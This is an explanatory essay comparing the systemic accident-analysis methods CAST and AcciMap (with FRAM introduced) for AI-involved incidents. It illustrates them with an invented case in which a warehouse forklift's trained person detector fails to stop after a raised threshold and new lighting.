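# CAST, AcciMap and FRAM Compared as Methods for Analysing AI-Involved Incidents

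## What systemic accident analysis is and when an incident involves AI

Systemic accident analysis explains harm by the interactions of a whole system (its people, organisations, rules and machines) rather than stopping at one failed part or one person's error. Three well-known methods are CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), AcciMap and FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method). Investigators use CAST to analyse an accident as a failure of control, AcciMap to diagram its causes from the event up to government, and FRAM to work out how ordinary variation in many activities combined. The people who devised these methods mostly had chemical plants, ferries and aircraft in mind. It is an open question whether the methods work as well when one part of the system learned its behaviour from data.

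The choice of method matters because investigators tend to find the kinds of cause that their method can represent. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued that an accident model imposes a pattern on what happened, and so influences both the data that investigators collect and the factors they call causes.

### From chains of events to whole systems

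The older view treats an accident as the result of a chain of events. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of industrial safety, compared this chain to a row of falling dominoes. The row ran from a worker's background, through a personal fault and an unsafe act, to the accident and the injury. In his model, removing one domino prevents the injury. The fault tree is a more elaborate version of the same idea. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through the combinations of failures that would be enough to cause it. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, compares eight methods on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, and traces the fault tree to Bell Laboratories in 1962. Investigators who look for a "root cause" follow the chain back to what looks like its beginning.

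Leveson accepts that explaining an accident as a chain of events works well for broken parts and fairly simple systems. Her first objection is that the chain has no fixed starting point, because every event has earlier ones behind it. Analysts stop tracing back when they get tired or are satisfied with the explanation, and an investigator who wants someone to blame will usually stop on reaching a suitable person.

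The causal links between events are also open to interpretation. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, in Colombia, when its pilot asked for clearance to fly via the Rozo radio beacon and then typed "R" into the flight computer. "R" was the code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes that the pilot made the request and then typed "R", but Leveson lists seven explanations of how the one led to the other. They include a captain who skipped the usual check with his colleague, a chart that used one code for Rozo while the computer used another, an airline that had not warned its crews about duplicate codes, and the absence of any worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the sequence, so an investigator can settle on one and learn little about the other six.

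Some accidents happen without any component failing. Leveson retells the case of a batch chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. It did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow therefore stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents were released into the atmosphere. More reliable components would not have prevented the accident, because the fault lay in how working components interacted.

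Jens Rasmussen had already supplied much of the alternative to the chain-of-events model. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes safety as something that a society controls on several levels, from government through regulators, companies and staff down to the hazardous process. People on every level, doing normal work under pressure to save money and effort, drift towards the edge of what is safe, until an ordinary variation sets off an accident. AcciMap came out of this work. Leveson adopted the idea of safety as control and extended it to the machinery. In her accident model, STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whether or not anything broke. CAST is the STAMP method for analysing an accident that has already happened. Erik Hollnagel, who created FRAM, moved furthest from the chain-of-events model. *The Functional Resonance Analysis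 Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) starts from the claim that things go right and go wrong in much the same way, because people make approximate adjustments to their work to suit the conditions they meet. These adjustments nearly always succeed, but occasionally several small ones coincide and amplify one another.

The founders of these methods disagree about which methods count as systemic. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) classifies FRAM as a linear chain-of-events model, alongside the domino model. Hollnagel lists STAMP among the methods that focus on why something went wrong, and presents FRAM as having no built-in model of how a system is organised or what causes what. So when two of these methods produce different findings about the same accident, the difference may come from this disagreement and not from anything about the accident.

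### AI-involved incidents and learned components

An AI-involved incident is an event that caused or nearly caused harm and in which an AI system played a part. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025, and adopted a working one that includes near misses as well as harm. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) similarly defines an incident, for that public collection of reported cases, as an alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, by contrast, limits "incident" to actual harm and calls an event that was only potentially harmful an "AI hazard". A delivery robot that brakes just short of a child would be an incident for the database and a hazard for the OECD. The wider definition seems better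 for learning from accidents, since a near miss and a collision can have identical causes and differ only by luck.

"Played a part" is a deliberately weak condition. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew on more than 200 cases from the same database and sorted the unintentional ones into AI failures, failures of the people overseeing the AI, and what she calls integration harm, which results from using the system in a particular setting, without any error. An incident can therefore involve AI even when the AI worked as designed. Hoffmann also requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, along a "chain of harm" that runs from deployment to outcome. This is again a chain of events, and because it starts at deployment, an investigator has to look further back to examine the choice of training data.

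A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A typical example is an image detector that finds people. Its developers collect pictures, label the ones that contain a person, and run a training procedure that adjusts the detector's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels well enough. Nobody can tell from reading those numbers what the detector will do with a new picture.

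This leaves an investigator with no written rule to inspect. The harmful instruction at the English reactor was expressed in words, so investigators could ask who gave it and why. But if a detector gives low scores to people in a certain light, no line of code tells it to do so. The investigator can run the detector again on the recorded images, alter them, and see how the score changes. These tests give a useful description of the detector's behaviour, but often don't explain it.

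Part of the reason will lie in which places, lighting and kinds of clothing the training pictures covered. The people who chose them may work for another company and may have chosen them years earlier. Leveson's account of software is somewhat harder to apply here. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) says that software does not "fail" but leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. Leveson attributes this mostly to requirements that rested on wrong or incomplete assumptions. With a learned component, the requirement can be sensible (stop for people) even though nobody intended, or even knew about, the behaviour that caused the harm. An analyst can stretch the idea of a requirement to cover the data, since a gap in the pictures is a kind of missing assumption, but has to know to look there.

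A learned component can also change without anyone redesigning it. Retraining replaces its internal numbers, so investigators who test the current version may not be testing the one that was running during the incident. The numbers can also stay the same while the surroundings change, for example with a new camera or a different season. This second kind of problem is much older than AI. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change, and one of her cases is the Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, which exploded in 2014 while operators were restarting it. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst in its reactors did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that the operators used to warm them. The composition of the catalyst then changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests, and everyone went on believing that a runaway reaction was impossible. With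 a learned component, engineers may also not know which changes matter. A chemist who hears of a new catalyst can at least name the reaction to test for, but the equivalent for a detector is much less clear.

Finally, a learned component can give a wrong output without any part being broken. If a detector's specification allows it to miss one person in a thousand, it is still within specification when it misses that person. An analyst could write "detector fails" in a fault-tree box, but Leveson long ago called boxes that read "Software Fails" useless and misleading, and this one would be no better. Ordinary software raises the same difficulty, as the reactor case shows. Learned components differ from it more in the missing rule and the dependence on data.

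None of the three methods requires the analyst to credit the AI with intentions. In STAMP, a controller is whatever issues the commands, whether a person or automation, and its model of the situation may be just the values of some variables in a program. An AcciMap can include conditions and events as well as decisions, so a low score from a detector can go on the diagram as a plain fact. Hollnagel allows technical functions alongside human and organisational ones, and his examples of things that perform them are a washing machine and an "intelligent" assistant (his quotation marks).

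### An invented example: the forklift

In this invented incident, an automated forklift moved pallets around a warehouse. A trained detector turned each image from the truck's camera into a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person ahead, and the truck stopped when the score reached a threshold. People usually scored 0.85, and the threshold was 0.50. The truck also stopped many times when nobody was in the way, which slowed the site, so a manager raised the threshold to 0.70. Later the site installed new lamps, under which people scored only about 0.62. Then a worker took a shortcut across the truck's path. The score was about 0.62, so the truck kept going and struck the worker.

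Write *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold, so that the truck stops whenever *s* ≥ *t*. There are four combinations of lamps and threshold:

| Lamps | Score *s* | Threshold *t* | Margin *s* − *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | Truck stops |
| Old | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | Truck stops |
| New | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Truck stops |
| New | 0.62 | 0.70 | −0.08 | Truck does not stop |

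The site began with a margin of 0.35. The new threshold used up 0.20 of it and the new lamps 0.23. It could afford either loss, but the two together come to 0.43. (In a real warehouse the scores would scatter around these typical values, so either change alone would probably have produced a few more misses. The example leaves the scatter out to keep the arithmetic plain.)

A traditional investigation handles this badly. FRAM's *Retrospective Analysis* describes the usual reasoning, which is that if X had not happened the accident would not have happened, and therefore X is the cause. The threshold, the lamps and the shortcut all pass that test. An investigator working backwards from the collision comes to the shortcut first and may well stop there, concluding that the worker was somewhere he should not have been. Rasmussen warned that people hardly ever follow rules to the letter, so after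 an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke one. He was therefore not surprised that accident reviews name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases.

The manager had a decent reason for raising the threshold but poor information for judging the risk. The manager's figures included the number of needless stops but not the number of missed people. Missed people are harder to count because a needless stop halts a truck in plain view, while a missed person may walk on without noticing. As Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." On these figures, the higher threshold appeared to have benefits and no drawbacks.

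Earlier, the supplier had trained the detector on pictures from other sites, so how it would score people under this warehouse's lamps, old or new, depended on how closely the warehouse happened to resemble those sites. The safety rules required the site to have a detector but did not require anyone to retest it after a change to the threshold or lighting, so the site fully complied with them on the day of the collision.

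## CAST: analysing an accident as a failure of control

CAST is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), whose basic unit is the constraint rather than the event. A constraint is a limit on behaviour that keeps a system safe, such as a maximum pressure for a reactor. An accident happens when a necessary constraint is missing, or when the people and devices responsible for one fail to enforce it.

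Leveson analyses the accident at the English chemical reactor, where no part had broken, by identifying a constraint that the software needed to enforce. Water had to be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst started to flow into the reactor, so the program always had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

Leveson also distinguishes safety from reliability. Engineers can measure how reliably a valve works on its own, but they cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing the plant around it. Similarly, nobody could have judged the safety of the detector in the forklift example without knowing the threshold.

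### Control loops and control structures

In STAMP, control loops enforce constraints. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, sends commands, or control actions, to the process it controls. It uses feedback from the process to update its process model, which is what it takes the state of the process to be. This model may hold only one or two variables for a thermostat, but a great many for air traffic control. Following the cybernetician Ross Ashby, Leveson gives four conditions for control: the controller must have a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out the system's state.

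Many accidents begin with a process model that doesn't match the actual state of the process. In one of Leveson's examples, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and their panel indicated that it had moved, although it had not. The panel was wired to show the electrical power to the valve, not its position. The operators acted sensibly on what the panel showed them, so "operator error" would be a poor explanation.

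An unsafe control action is a command, or the lack of one, that leads to a hazard. Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, distinguishes four types, which are easy to picture with the brakes of an automated truck:

- The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard (it releases the brakes while somebody is standing in front).
- The controller does not give a command that safety requires (it never brakes for the person ahead).
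- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order (it brakes when the person is already too close).
- The controller keeps up a continuous command for too long or too short a time (it brakes, but lets go before the truck has come to rest).

Control loops combine into a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Legislatures and regulators are usually at the top, companies and managers in the middle, and operators, automation and the physical process at the bottom. Leveson draws two such hierarchies, one for developing the system and one for operating it. The manufacturer should tell the operator what it assumed about conditions of use, and the operator should report back how the system performs. Rasmussen's model covers only operation and takes engineering and manufacturing as given. This matters for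 learned components because so much of their behaviour comes from development. Leveson's 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, builds STAMP from the same ideas of constraints, control structure and process models.

### The five steps, applied to the forklift

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) divides the method into five steps. The analyst gathers basic information, models the control structure, analyses each component's part in the loss, looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, and creates an improvement programme.

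The basic information consists of the loss, the hazard, the safety constraint and the events. In the forklift example, the loss is an injury to a worker. The hazard, meaning a system state that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough, is a truck driving on towards a person in its path. The constraint is that the truck must stop for anyone in its path. The events are the higher threshold, the new lamps, the shortcut, the low score and the collision. The wording of the constraint already influences the analysis, because an analyst who wrote "workers must keep out of the truck's path" would be likely to end up blaming the worker.

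For the second step the analyst draws the control structure as it stood at the time of the loss. The forklift's structure also fits in a table:

| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it had | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the safety rules | The site, by requiring a detector | Whether the site had a detector | Whether the detector still worked after a change |
| Supplier | The detector, by training it | Results on pictures from other sites | How people scored in this warehouse |
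| Manager | The truck, by setting the threshold | Number of needless stops | Number of missed people, and their scores |
| Truck's control program | The truck's motion, by braking | The detector's score | Any second sign that a person was ahead |

In the third step, the analyst examines these controllers one at a time, starting at the bottom and moving up. For each, the analyst writes down what it was responsible for, what unsafe control actions it took, and why. Leveson assumes that hardly anyone does something they expect to end in an accident, so the useful question is why the action made sense at the time. Phrases such as "she should have" are a sign of hindsight and do little to explain why somebody acted as they did.

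Leveson's analysis of the Moerdijk explosion gives an example of a good answer. The operators thought the reactor was warming up too slowly, so they added heat when it was already too hot. Leveson found that nobody had trained them to start up the plant, that they expected alarms and swings in pressure during a restart, and that they had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising.

In the forklift example, the truck's control program failed to brake when a person was ahead, which is the second type of unsafe control action. Its process model held only whether a person was in the way, and the low score set this to "no". The manager took an unsafe control action of the first type by raising the threshold, using a process model that left out people the detector missed. The supplier delivered a detector without knowing how it would score people in this warehouse. The people who wrote the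 rules treated the presence of a detector as a sign of safety. Similarly, inspectors at Moerdijk mostly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper, with a few spot checks on whether anyone used them.

The example does not give the worker's reason for taking the shortcut. Leveson often had the same problem in her Moerdijk analysis, because she worked from the official report after the investigation had ended. Where the report lacked information she needed, she included a question the investigators could have asked. In this example, investigators could ask what the usual route was like, whether other people also took the shortcut, and whether the trucks had always stopped for them before.

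CAST directs the analyst to look for feedback the manager lacked, but the analyst has to work out which measurements would have helped. A count of missed people would have stayed at zero until the lamps changed, because the truck still stopped for people under the old lamps after the manager raised the threshold. Every entry after that would have been a near miss. The scores would have given an earlier warning. The margin between a typical score and the threshold more than halved on the day the manager raised the threshold, when nobody was yet in danger. After the site changed the lamps, a test with somebody standing at a safe distance in front of a truck would have given a score too low to stop it.

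In the fourth step, the analyst checks the whole structure for problems that belong to no single controller. Leveson lists safety culture, the system for keeping safety information, communication between controllers, and changes over time. In the warehouse, the manager and whoever ordered the lamps each used up part of the same margin without knowing about the other. The person who ordered the lamps does not appear in the table, and a first draft of the diagram could easily leave out the order too, because few analysts would think of it as a command to a truck. The link between development and operation was also weak. If the supplier had stated which lighting its training pictures covered, the site would have had a reason to test the detector before changing the lamps.

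The last step turns these findings into an improvement programme. The quickest remedy is to return the threshold to 0.50, but this brings back the needless stops and leaves the site exposed to the next change of lamps or camera. Leveson calls such repairs "whack-a-mole" because they remove a symptom and leave the flaw that produced it. A CAST programme would more likely make one person responsible for the margin, have the truck record its scores, require a test after any change to the threshold, lighting or camera, and require the supplier to state what conditions it trained the detector for. Someone would still have to deal with the needless stops, or the next manager would have the same good reason to raise the threshold.

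### When the controller has learned its behaviour

According to Leveson, a process model must contain the relations that should hold between the system's variables, the variables' current values, and the ways the process can change. Investigators can recover some of this for the forklift. The stopping rule is a line of ordinary code, and they could read the detector's score at the time of the accident from a log. They can therefore establish that the truck's program had registered no person ahead, but not how the detector arrived at its score.

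CAST's central question, why a controller's actions made sense at the time, is less useful when the controller is a model. The manager can explain why raising the threshold made sense, but the inquiry into the detector may end at "the model scored it low", which only restates the event.

Leveson notes that a process model can be wrong from the beginning, or can become wrong because feedback is incorrect, missing or delayed. The detector's model may have been wrong from the beginning because the training pictures included nothing like the new lighting, or it may have become wrong because the new lamps dazzled the camera and the detector received a poor image. Investigators can partly distinguish these causes by looking at the recorded images. If they can barely make out the worker, they should suspect the camera, and if the worker is plainly visible, they should look at the training. This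 test doesn't explain the detector's internal workings, but it is worth doing because the two problems have quite different remedies.

The analyst also has to decide where to put the detector on the diagram. It can be drawn as part of the controller, which makes the finding a flawed process model, or as a sensor, which makes the finding incorrect feedback. The second option is as legitimate as the first, since Leveson accepts that software may now do the work of sensors. But an analyst who chooses it may treat the detector as a bought-in instrument that gave a bad reading, recommend a better one, and never ask how the supplier trained it.

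The analyst can keep that question open by drawing training as a second control loop, much slower than the one that works the brakes. The engineers are the controllers, the detector is the process they control, and a training run is their command. The feedback consists of test results and reports of how the detector performs at customers' sites. Walsh and Schulker do something similar in a study of a healthcare algorithm, where their diagram shows training as a control action by the engineers.

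Work on systems that alter their own behaviour while running provides a precedent. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, separate a managed system, which does the job, from a managing system, which changes how the managed system does it. They criticise earlier methods for looking for causes of hazards only in the managed system, when the managing system can also cause them. An investigator who examines the detector but not its training could miss causes in the same way.

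Diemert and Weber also sort changes by how far engineers can check them beforehand. At one end, the managing system picks from a fixed list of settings that engineers have already shown to be safe in any conditions. At the other, engineers cannot list the settings or prove them safe in advance, so the system has to assess each change as it comes. Retraining a detector looks more like the second case, because the engineers do not know what detector they will get until they have trained it. The comparison is loose, since Diemert and Weber's managing system is software that acts by itself, while the supplier's loop relies on people and may take months.

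Once training is on the diagram, the analyst can check it for the four types of unsafe control action. The engineers may release a detector trained on the wrong pictures. They may fail to retrain it when a site's lighting changes, or retrain it only after an accident. They may stop collecting pictures too soon, before they have covered a winter or a night shift. Identifiable people make all of these decisions, so the analyst can again ask why the decisions made sense to them.

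Delay is a separate problem. Leveson observes that slow loops respond poorly to disturbances, and that a common remedy is to hand control to a lower level that gets its information sooner. The warehouse manager had such a control, the threshold, and could change it in minutes. But the manager did not know what the slow loop had produced, which anyone using the fast control needs to know.

Ashby's conditions show how much of this an organisation can fix. The engineers had a goal and a means of affecting the detector, but no way to find out its state in this warehouse. A reporting channel would largely solve that problem, but the engineers would still have only a rough model of how a given set of pictures shapes what the detector does. A CAST analysis of a learned component can therefore often explain why nobody caught the bad behaviour, but it explains much less about why the behaviour arose.

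### Objections and replies

CAST takes a lot of work to apply. An online commentary on Leveson's 2004 paper calls STAMP demanding because the analyst has to model an entire structure of people, organisations and machines. Even the small forklift example needed four controllers, and then a fifth for the lamps. A real analysis would need interviews with people at the site and the supplier, and with the people who wrote the rules, preferably while they all still remembered what they had thought.

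One reply is that analysts can vary the level of detail in these diagrams to suit the analysis, which Diemert and Weber count as a strength. Another is that the results justify the effort. A 2024 CAST analysis of an error involving laboratory tests, summarised by MIT, produced dozens of recommendations beyond the changes made after the first investigation. This suggests that CAST finds problems other investigations miss. But Leveson was one of the analysts, and a long list of recommendations does not necessarily mean fewer accidents, since a hospital may well carry out only the easy ones.

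Leveson comes closest to answering the objection about expertise when she discusses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the STAMP method for finding hazards before an accident. Researchers have compared STPA with HAZOP, an older method in which a team looks for ways that a plant could deviate from its intended operation. Leveson says that the HAZOP teams in these comparisons are usually expert while the STPA teams are often inexperienced, so STPA isn't tested fairly. In the comparison she considers the most scientific, each team included people with over ten years' experience of its own method. Her defence of STPA is fair, but it also partly supports the objection, because if a fair test takes people with ten years' practice, a company investigating its first AI-involved incident will probably not get the best out of CAST either.

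Another objection is that a control structure imposes a hierarchy on relations that are not hierarchical. Leveson answers that "control" does not mean rigid command. In her sense, policies, procedures, shared values and an organisation's general culture all control behaviour, and an analyst can include them. This answers the charge that STAMP models every workplace as a military hierarchy, but it makes "control" a very broad term, and the analyst still has to place some components above others in the diagram.

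The supplier and the warehouse illustrate this, because neither gives the other orders. If the analyst draws the supplier above the site, the supplier's duty is to instruct, and the finding is that the supplier never stated the limits of its detector. If the analyst draws the site above the supplier, as the paying customer, the finding is that the site never specified its lighting. Both findings are true, but an analyst who draws only one arrow may report only one of them, and may not notice that the choice of arrow determined which company appears to be at fault. Drawing both arrows is sensible, even if the diagram then looks less like a hierarchy.

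## AcciMap: tracing causes from the event up to government

An AcciMap is a stack of levels, with equipment at the bottom and government at the top. The analyst writes each decision, action or condition in a box on its level and draws arrows from causes to effects. Rasmussen published an early one in 1997, which traced how a truck came to spill oil into a drinking water supply. Because the arrows stand for influence rather than command, AcciMap avoids some of the trouble that CAST has with the supplier and the warehouse. The analyst can include the supplier among the causes of the collision without deciding whether it ranks above or below the site.

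### Rasmussen's risk management framework

The levels come from Rasmussen's account of how a society controls a dangerous process. The work is at the bottom, followed by staff, management, the company, regulators and associations (such as trade unions), and government at the top. Laws, regulations, company policies and plans pass down through these levels, and people on each level add detail to suit local conditions. Observations, work logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass up, and without this information about how its rules work in practice, a government has little chance of correcting them.

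Academic researchers tend to study only one level. Rasmussen complained that management theory had lost touch with what managers actually manage, and treated running a hospital and running a bank as the same profession. He wanted studies that span the levels, from the law down to one particular hazard. He also pointed out that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than legislation. Regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules, and a supplier could retrain a detector many times in that period.

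The framework also explains why safe work becomes unsafe. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three boundaries set by the company's financial survival, acceptable workload and safety. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff look for the least effort, and both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Under steady pressure, these variations add up to a drift towards the safety boundary, even if nobody decides to work unsafely.

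Layers of protection can hide this drift, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others hold. In the warehouse, the higher threshold hurt nobody at first, but the manager's margin of safety then depended on what somebody else did about the lamps.

Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions about the ship's stability, truck loads, passenger numbers, the berths at two ports and the sailing schedule. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money in their own department, and none of them could see the whole situation. He argues that without the final trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident later.

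Stanton draws seven claims about road collisions from this framework. They apply equally well to other accidents:

1. An accident has many contributing causes, not one bad decision or action.
2. Many people and organisations contribute, not only those at the scene.
3. The causes interact, and their combined effect can go beyond what any of them would do alone.
4. Decisions and events on all levels of the system are connected.
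5. Communication and feedback between levels are poor or missing, so the problem is not confined to one level.
6. Behaviour on several levels migrates from safe to unsafe under economic and other pressures.
7. Several triggering events coincide, each of which would probably have caused no serious problem by itself.

According to Stanton, an AcciMap can represent all of these except the migration, which would need a moving diagram. This limitation matters in the forklift case because a box can record that the manager raised the threshold, but the map has no good way to show the margin shrinking over time.

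### Making an Actor Map and an AcciMap

Stanton begins with an Actor Map, which lists the people and organisations at each level that may have influenced the accident. He then asks what each one did or failed to do. The answers become the boxes in the AcciMap. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, work in the opposite order. They draw AcciMaps of several similar accidents, merge them into a general map, and use that to make an Actor Map for planning their interviews. Starting with the actors is more practical for a single accident. But a regulator with a dozen similar incidents should consider Rasmussen and Svedung's procedure, since they warn that improvements based on one accident will probably be ad hoc.

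The analyst first chooses the levels. The original six are:

- government policy and budgeting
- regulatory bodies and associations
- local government and company management
- technical and operational management
- physical processes and the activities of the people involved
- equipment and surroundings

Stanton uses eight levels, adding national committees and international influences at the top. The extra levels can include the bodies that write technical standards, so they are useful when the accident involves a product sold in many countries.

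Next, the analyst fills in the boxes. HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from a human-performance group in the oil and gas industry, recommends starting at the bottom with the immediate physical events and human actions, then asking what contributed to each from higher up. In the truck accident, the bottom levels contain a snowfall, another truck blocking the road, a boulder at the roadside and the rupture of the tank. Higher boxes include the haulage firm's schedule, competition in the trade, the road maintenance budget and the regulations on tank design. The guide also recommends wording each box to show how things could have gone differently ("inadequate training", not "training") and not singling out individuals in boxes on the organisational levels.

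An arrow from A to B means that B would probably not have occurred without A, and that B follows directly from A, with no missing step between them. HPOG uses both conditions as tests. The first is the same "if X had not happened" reasoning that leads a traditional investigator to blame the worker's shortcut. AcciMap makes better use of it because the analyst applies it to every link and keeps all those that pass.

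The test does not determine where to stop tracing causes. HPOG concedes that one could in theory follow any chain of causes back to the Big Bang, and advises tracing each at least as far as the organisation. Leveson's complaint that a chain of events has no natural starting point therefore still applies, although an analyst whose diagram includes a level for government is less likely to stop at the shop floor.

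Published guidelines also differ over what the levels mean. Rasmussen treats them as levels of society. *Guidelines for AcciMap analysis* (2009), a chapter by Kate Branford, Andrew Hopkins and Neelam Naikar, arranges causes by how remote they are from the outcome. The two arrangements usually match, because governments are remote from most accidents, but they can differ when a supplier is involved.

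Finally, the analyst works through the boxes and derives recommendations. HPOG asks for at least one for every cause that somebody could change, control or compensate for, and groups them by the party that would have to act. Rasmussen and Svedung say the map is for designing better systems, not for allocating responsibility. They look for "factors sensitive to improvement", so a decision that broke no rule still belongs on the map if a different decision could have changed the course of events.

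### The forklift example as an AcciMap

A first draft for the forklift might contain these boxes:

| Level | Boxes |
|---|---|
| Government | None yet |
| Regulators and associations | Safety rules require a detector but no retest after a change |
| Company management | Site is under pressure for throughput; supplier trains detector on pictures from other sites |
| Technical and operational management | Manager raises threshold to 0.70; site orders new lamps; nobody retests detector |
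| Physical processes and activities | Worker takes shortcut; detector scores worker at about 0.62; truck does not stop; truck strikes worker |
| Equipment and surroundings | New lamps light the truck's path |

Most of the links are easy to test. The truck would have stopped with either the old threshold or the old lamps, so both changes get an arrow. The link from the safety rules to the missing retest also seems sound, because the site complied with the rules it had and would probably have complied with a stricter one. The link from the missing retest to the collision holds only if the retest would have put somebody in front of a truck under the new lamps.

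The AcciMap should not have an arrow from "manager's figures leave out missed people" to "manager raises threshold". The CAST analysis found that a count of missed people would still have been zero when the manager raised the threshold, so it would have given the manager no reason to hesitate. The analyst should instead draw a box for the missing record of scores.

The pressure for throughput gets more weight in the map than in the CAST analysis, where it was part of the manager's reason for an unsafe control action. Here it has its own box at the company level, so it needs its own recommendation, which might be targets that allow for some needless stops or money for a detector that causes fewer of them. The gap in the safety rules is now a cause outside both companies, and closing it would protect people in every warehouse the rules cover. The supplier's training data appears two levels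 above the collision, although the supplier may have collected it years earlier in another country. At the lower levels, whoever orders lamps should have to tell whoever sets the threshold, and somebody should find out why the worker took the shortcut. The empty government level should prompt investigators to ask who approved the rules and what they knew about trained detectors.

An AcciMap can also leave out influences that run upwards. The pressure for throughput came partly from the detector, which kept stopping the truck when nobody was there. That influence runs from the equipment up to the manager, but HPOG's convention is that every arrow points down towards the outcome. An analyst who follows it will write "pressure for throughput" at the company level and leave out where it came from. The map will then show that the detector missed one person, but not that its false alarms had given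 the manager a reason to raise the threshold. It would be better to break the convention and draw the upward arrow.

### The learned component as a box

In most AcciMaps the detector would be one or two boxes near the bottom, such as "detector misses person". HPOG encourages this wording by advising analysts to state the actual failures at that level, with "life raft failed to inflate" as an example. An investigator can take a life raft apart and find the faulty valve, but "detector misses person" explains very little, even though it has the same form and looks just as complete.

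AcciMap's notation doesn't require the analyst to trace causes beyond the detector. Rasmussen and Svedung provide a symbol for a precondition that the analyst has not evaluated further. Using that symbol for the detector would at least show readers that the inquiry had stopped there, which a plain box would not. Stanton's AcciMap of the Tempe crash has a few boxes for what the car detected and how the car classified it, but none that names training data.

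HPOG's instruction to ask how each cause occurred leads an analyst to the training pictures, but the new link is hard to test. An analyst can check whether the lamps lowered the score by photographing people under both kinds of lamp and running the detector on the pictures. Checking whether the choice of training pictures lowered it requires retraining the detector on pictures taken under similar lamps and comparing the scores, and only the supplier is likely to have the data and equipment for this. Training also involves some randomness, so a higher score from one retrained detector would be weak evidence. An AcciMap uses the same arrow for both links, so a reader can't tell which one the analyst has tested and which is a plausible guess.

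The supplier is also awkward to place. Leveson's criticism that Rasmussen's model takes engineering and manufacturing as given applies more to the basic hierarchy than to the maps. The map of the truck accident includes the tank supplier's design practice. Rasmussen and Svedung's Actor Map for the transport of dangerous goods puts eight kinds of company on one level, including the makers of vehicles and tanks, and a detector's supplier could go there too.

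But a supplier has its own levels. Its directors set the budget for collecting pictures, its engineers choose which ones to use, and its staff or a subcontractor label them. If the analyst uses a single set of levels, the labelling goes near the bottom, next to the collision, although it may have happened years earlier in a different company. If the analyst arranges causes by remoteness, as Branford does, the labelling moves up, possibly above the warehouse's own management, which has more power over the truck than any labeller. HPOG uses a simpler scheme in which causes are "external" when they lie beyond the control of the organisations involved. The supplier's position then depends on whether the analyst counts it as involved, and HPOG's examples of external causes include government, regulators and society but not suppliers.

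One solution is to draw two stacks, one for the supplier and one for the site, which meet at the detector. A company that sells training pictures to several suppliers could have a third. This takes more work, but the analyst then has to name somebody at each level of each company. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists the traceability of requirements and responsibilities among the areas where AI developers have yet to learn from past disasters. If the supplier kept no record of who chose the pictures or why, the supplier's stack will have gaps that deserve a recommendation.

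### Working without a list of causes

AcciMap has no built-in list of causes, so an analyst can add a box that reads "training pictures did not include this kind of lamp" without needing an existing category for it. This also makes the method easy to use in new fields. Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, in *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, reviewed 26 studies that used AcciMap between 2000 and 2015, in areas ranging from rail and aviation to public health and policing. Most kept the six levels, and the others mainly relabelled them to fit.

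This freedom makes AcciMap analyses less consistent. Of the 26 studies, 15 did not explain how the map was built, and the number of causes ranged from 7 to 71, with an average of 38. That range shows how little the method settles in advance, though it does not prove that analysts disagree, because the accidents differed and some authors wanted only an overview. Stanton adds that the lack of shared categories makes it harder to combine many cases. This matters for AI-involved incidents, where a regulator would like to know how often the training data contributed. If one analyst writes "detector misses person" and another writes "unrepresentative images", counting the boxes will not show that they may mean the same thing.

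Several researchers have therefore written lists of contributing factors. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) evaluates one for organisers of outdoor activities, with 14 broad codes divided into 107 specific factors. Igene (2021), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, argues for adding a list to Branford's version of AcciMap when analysing healthcare incidents that involve IT. For AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

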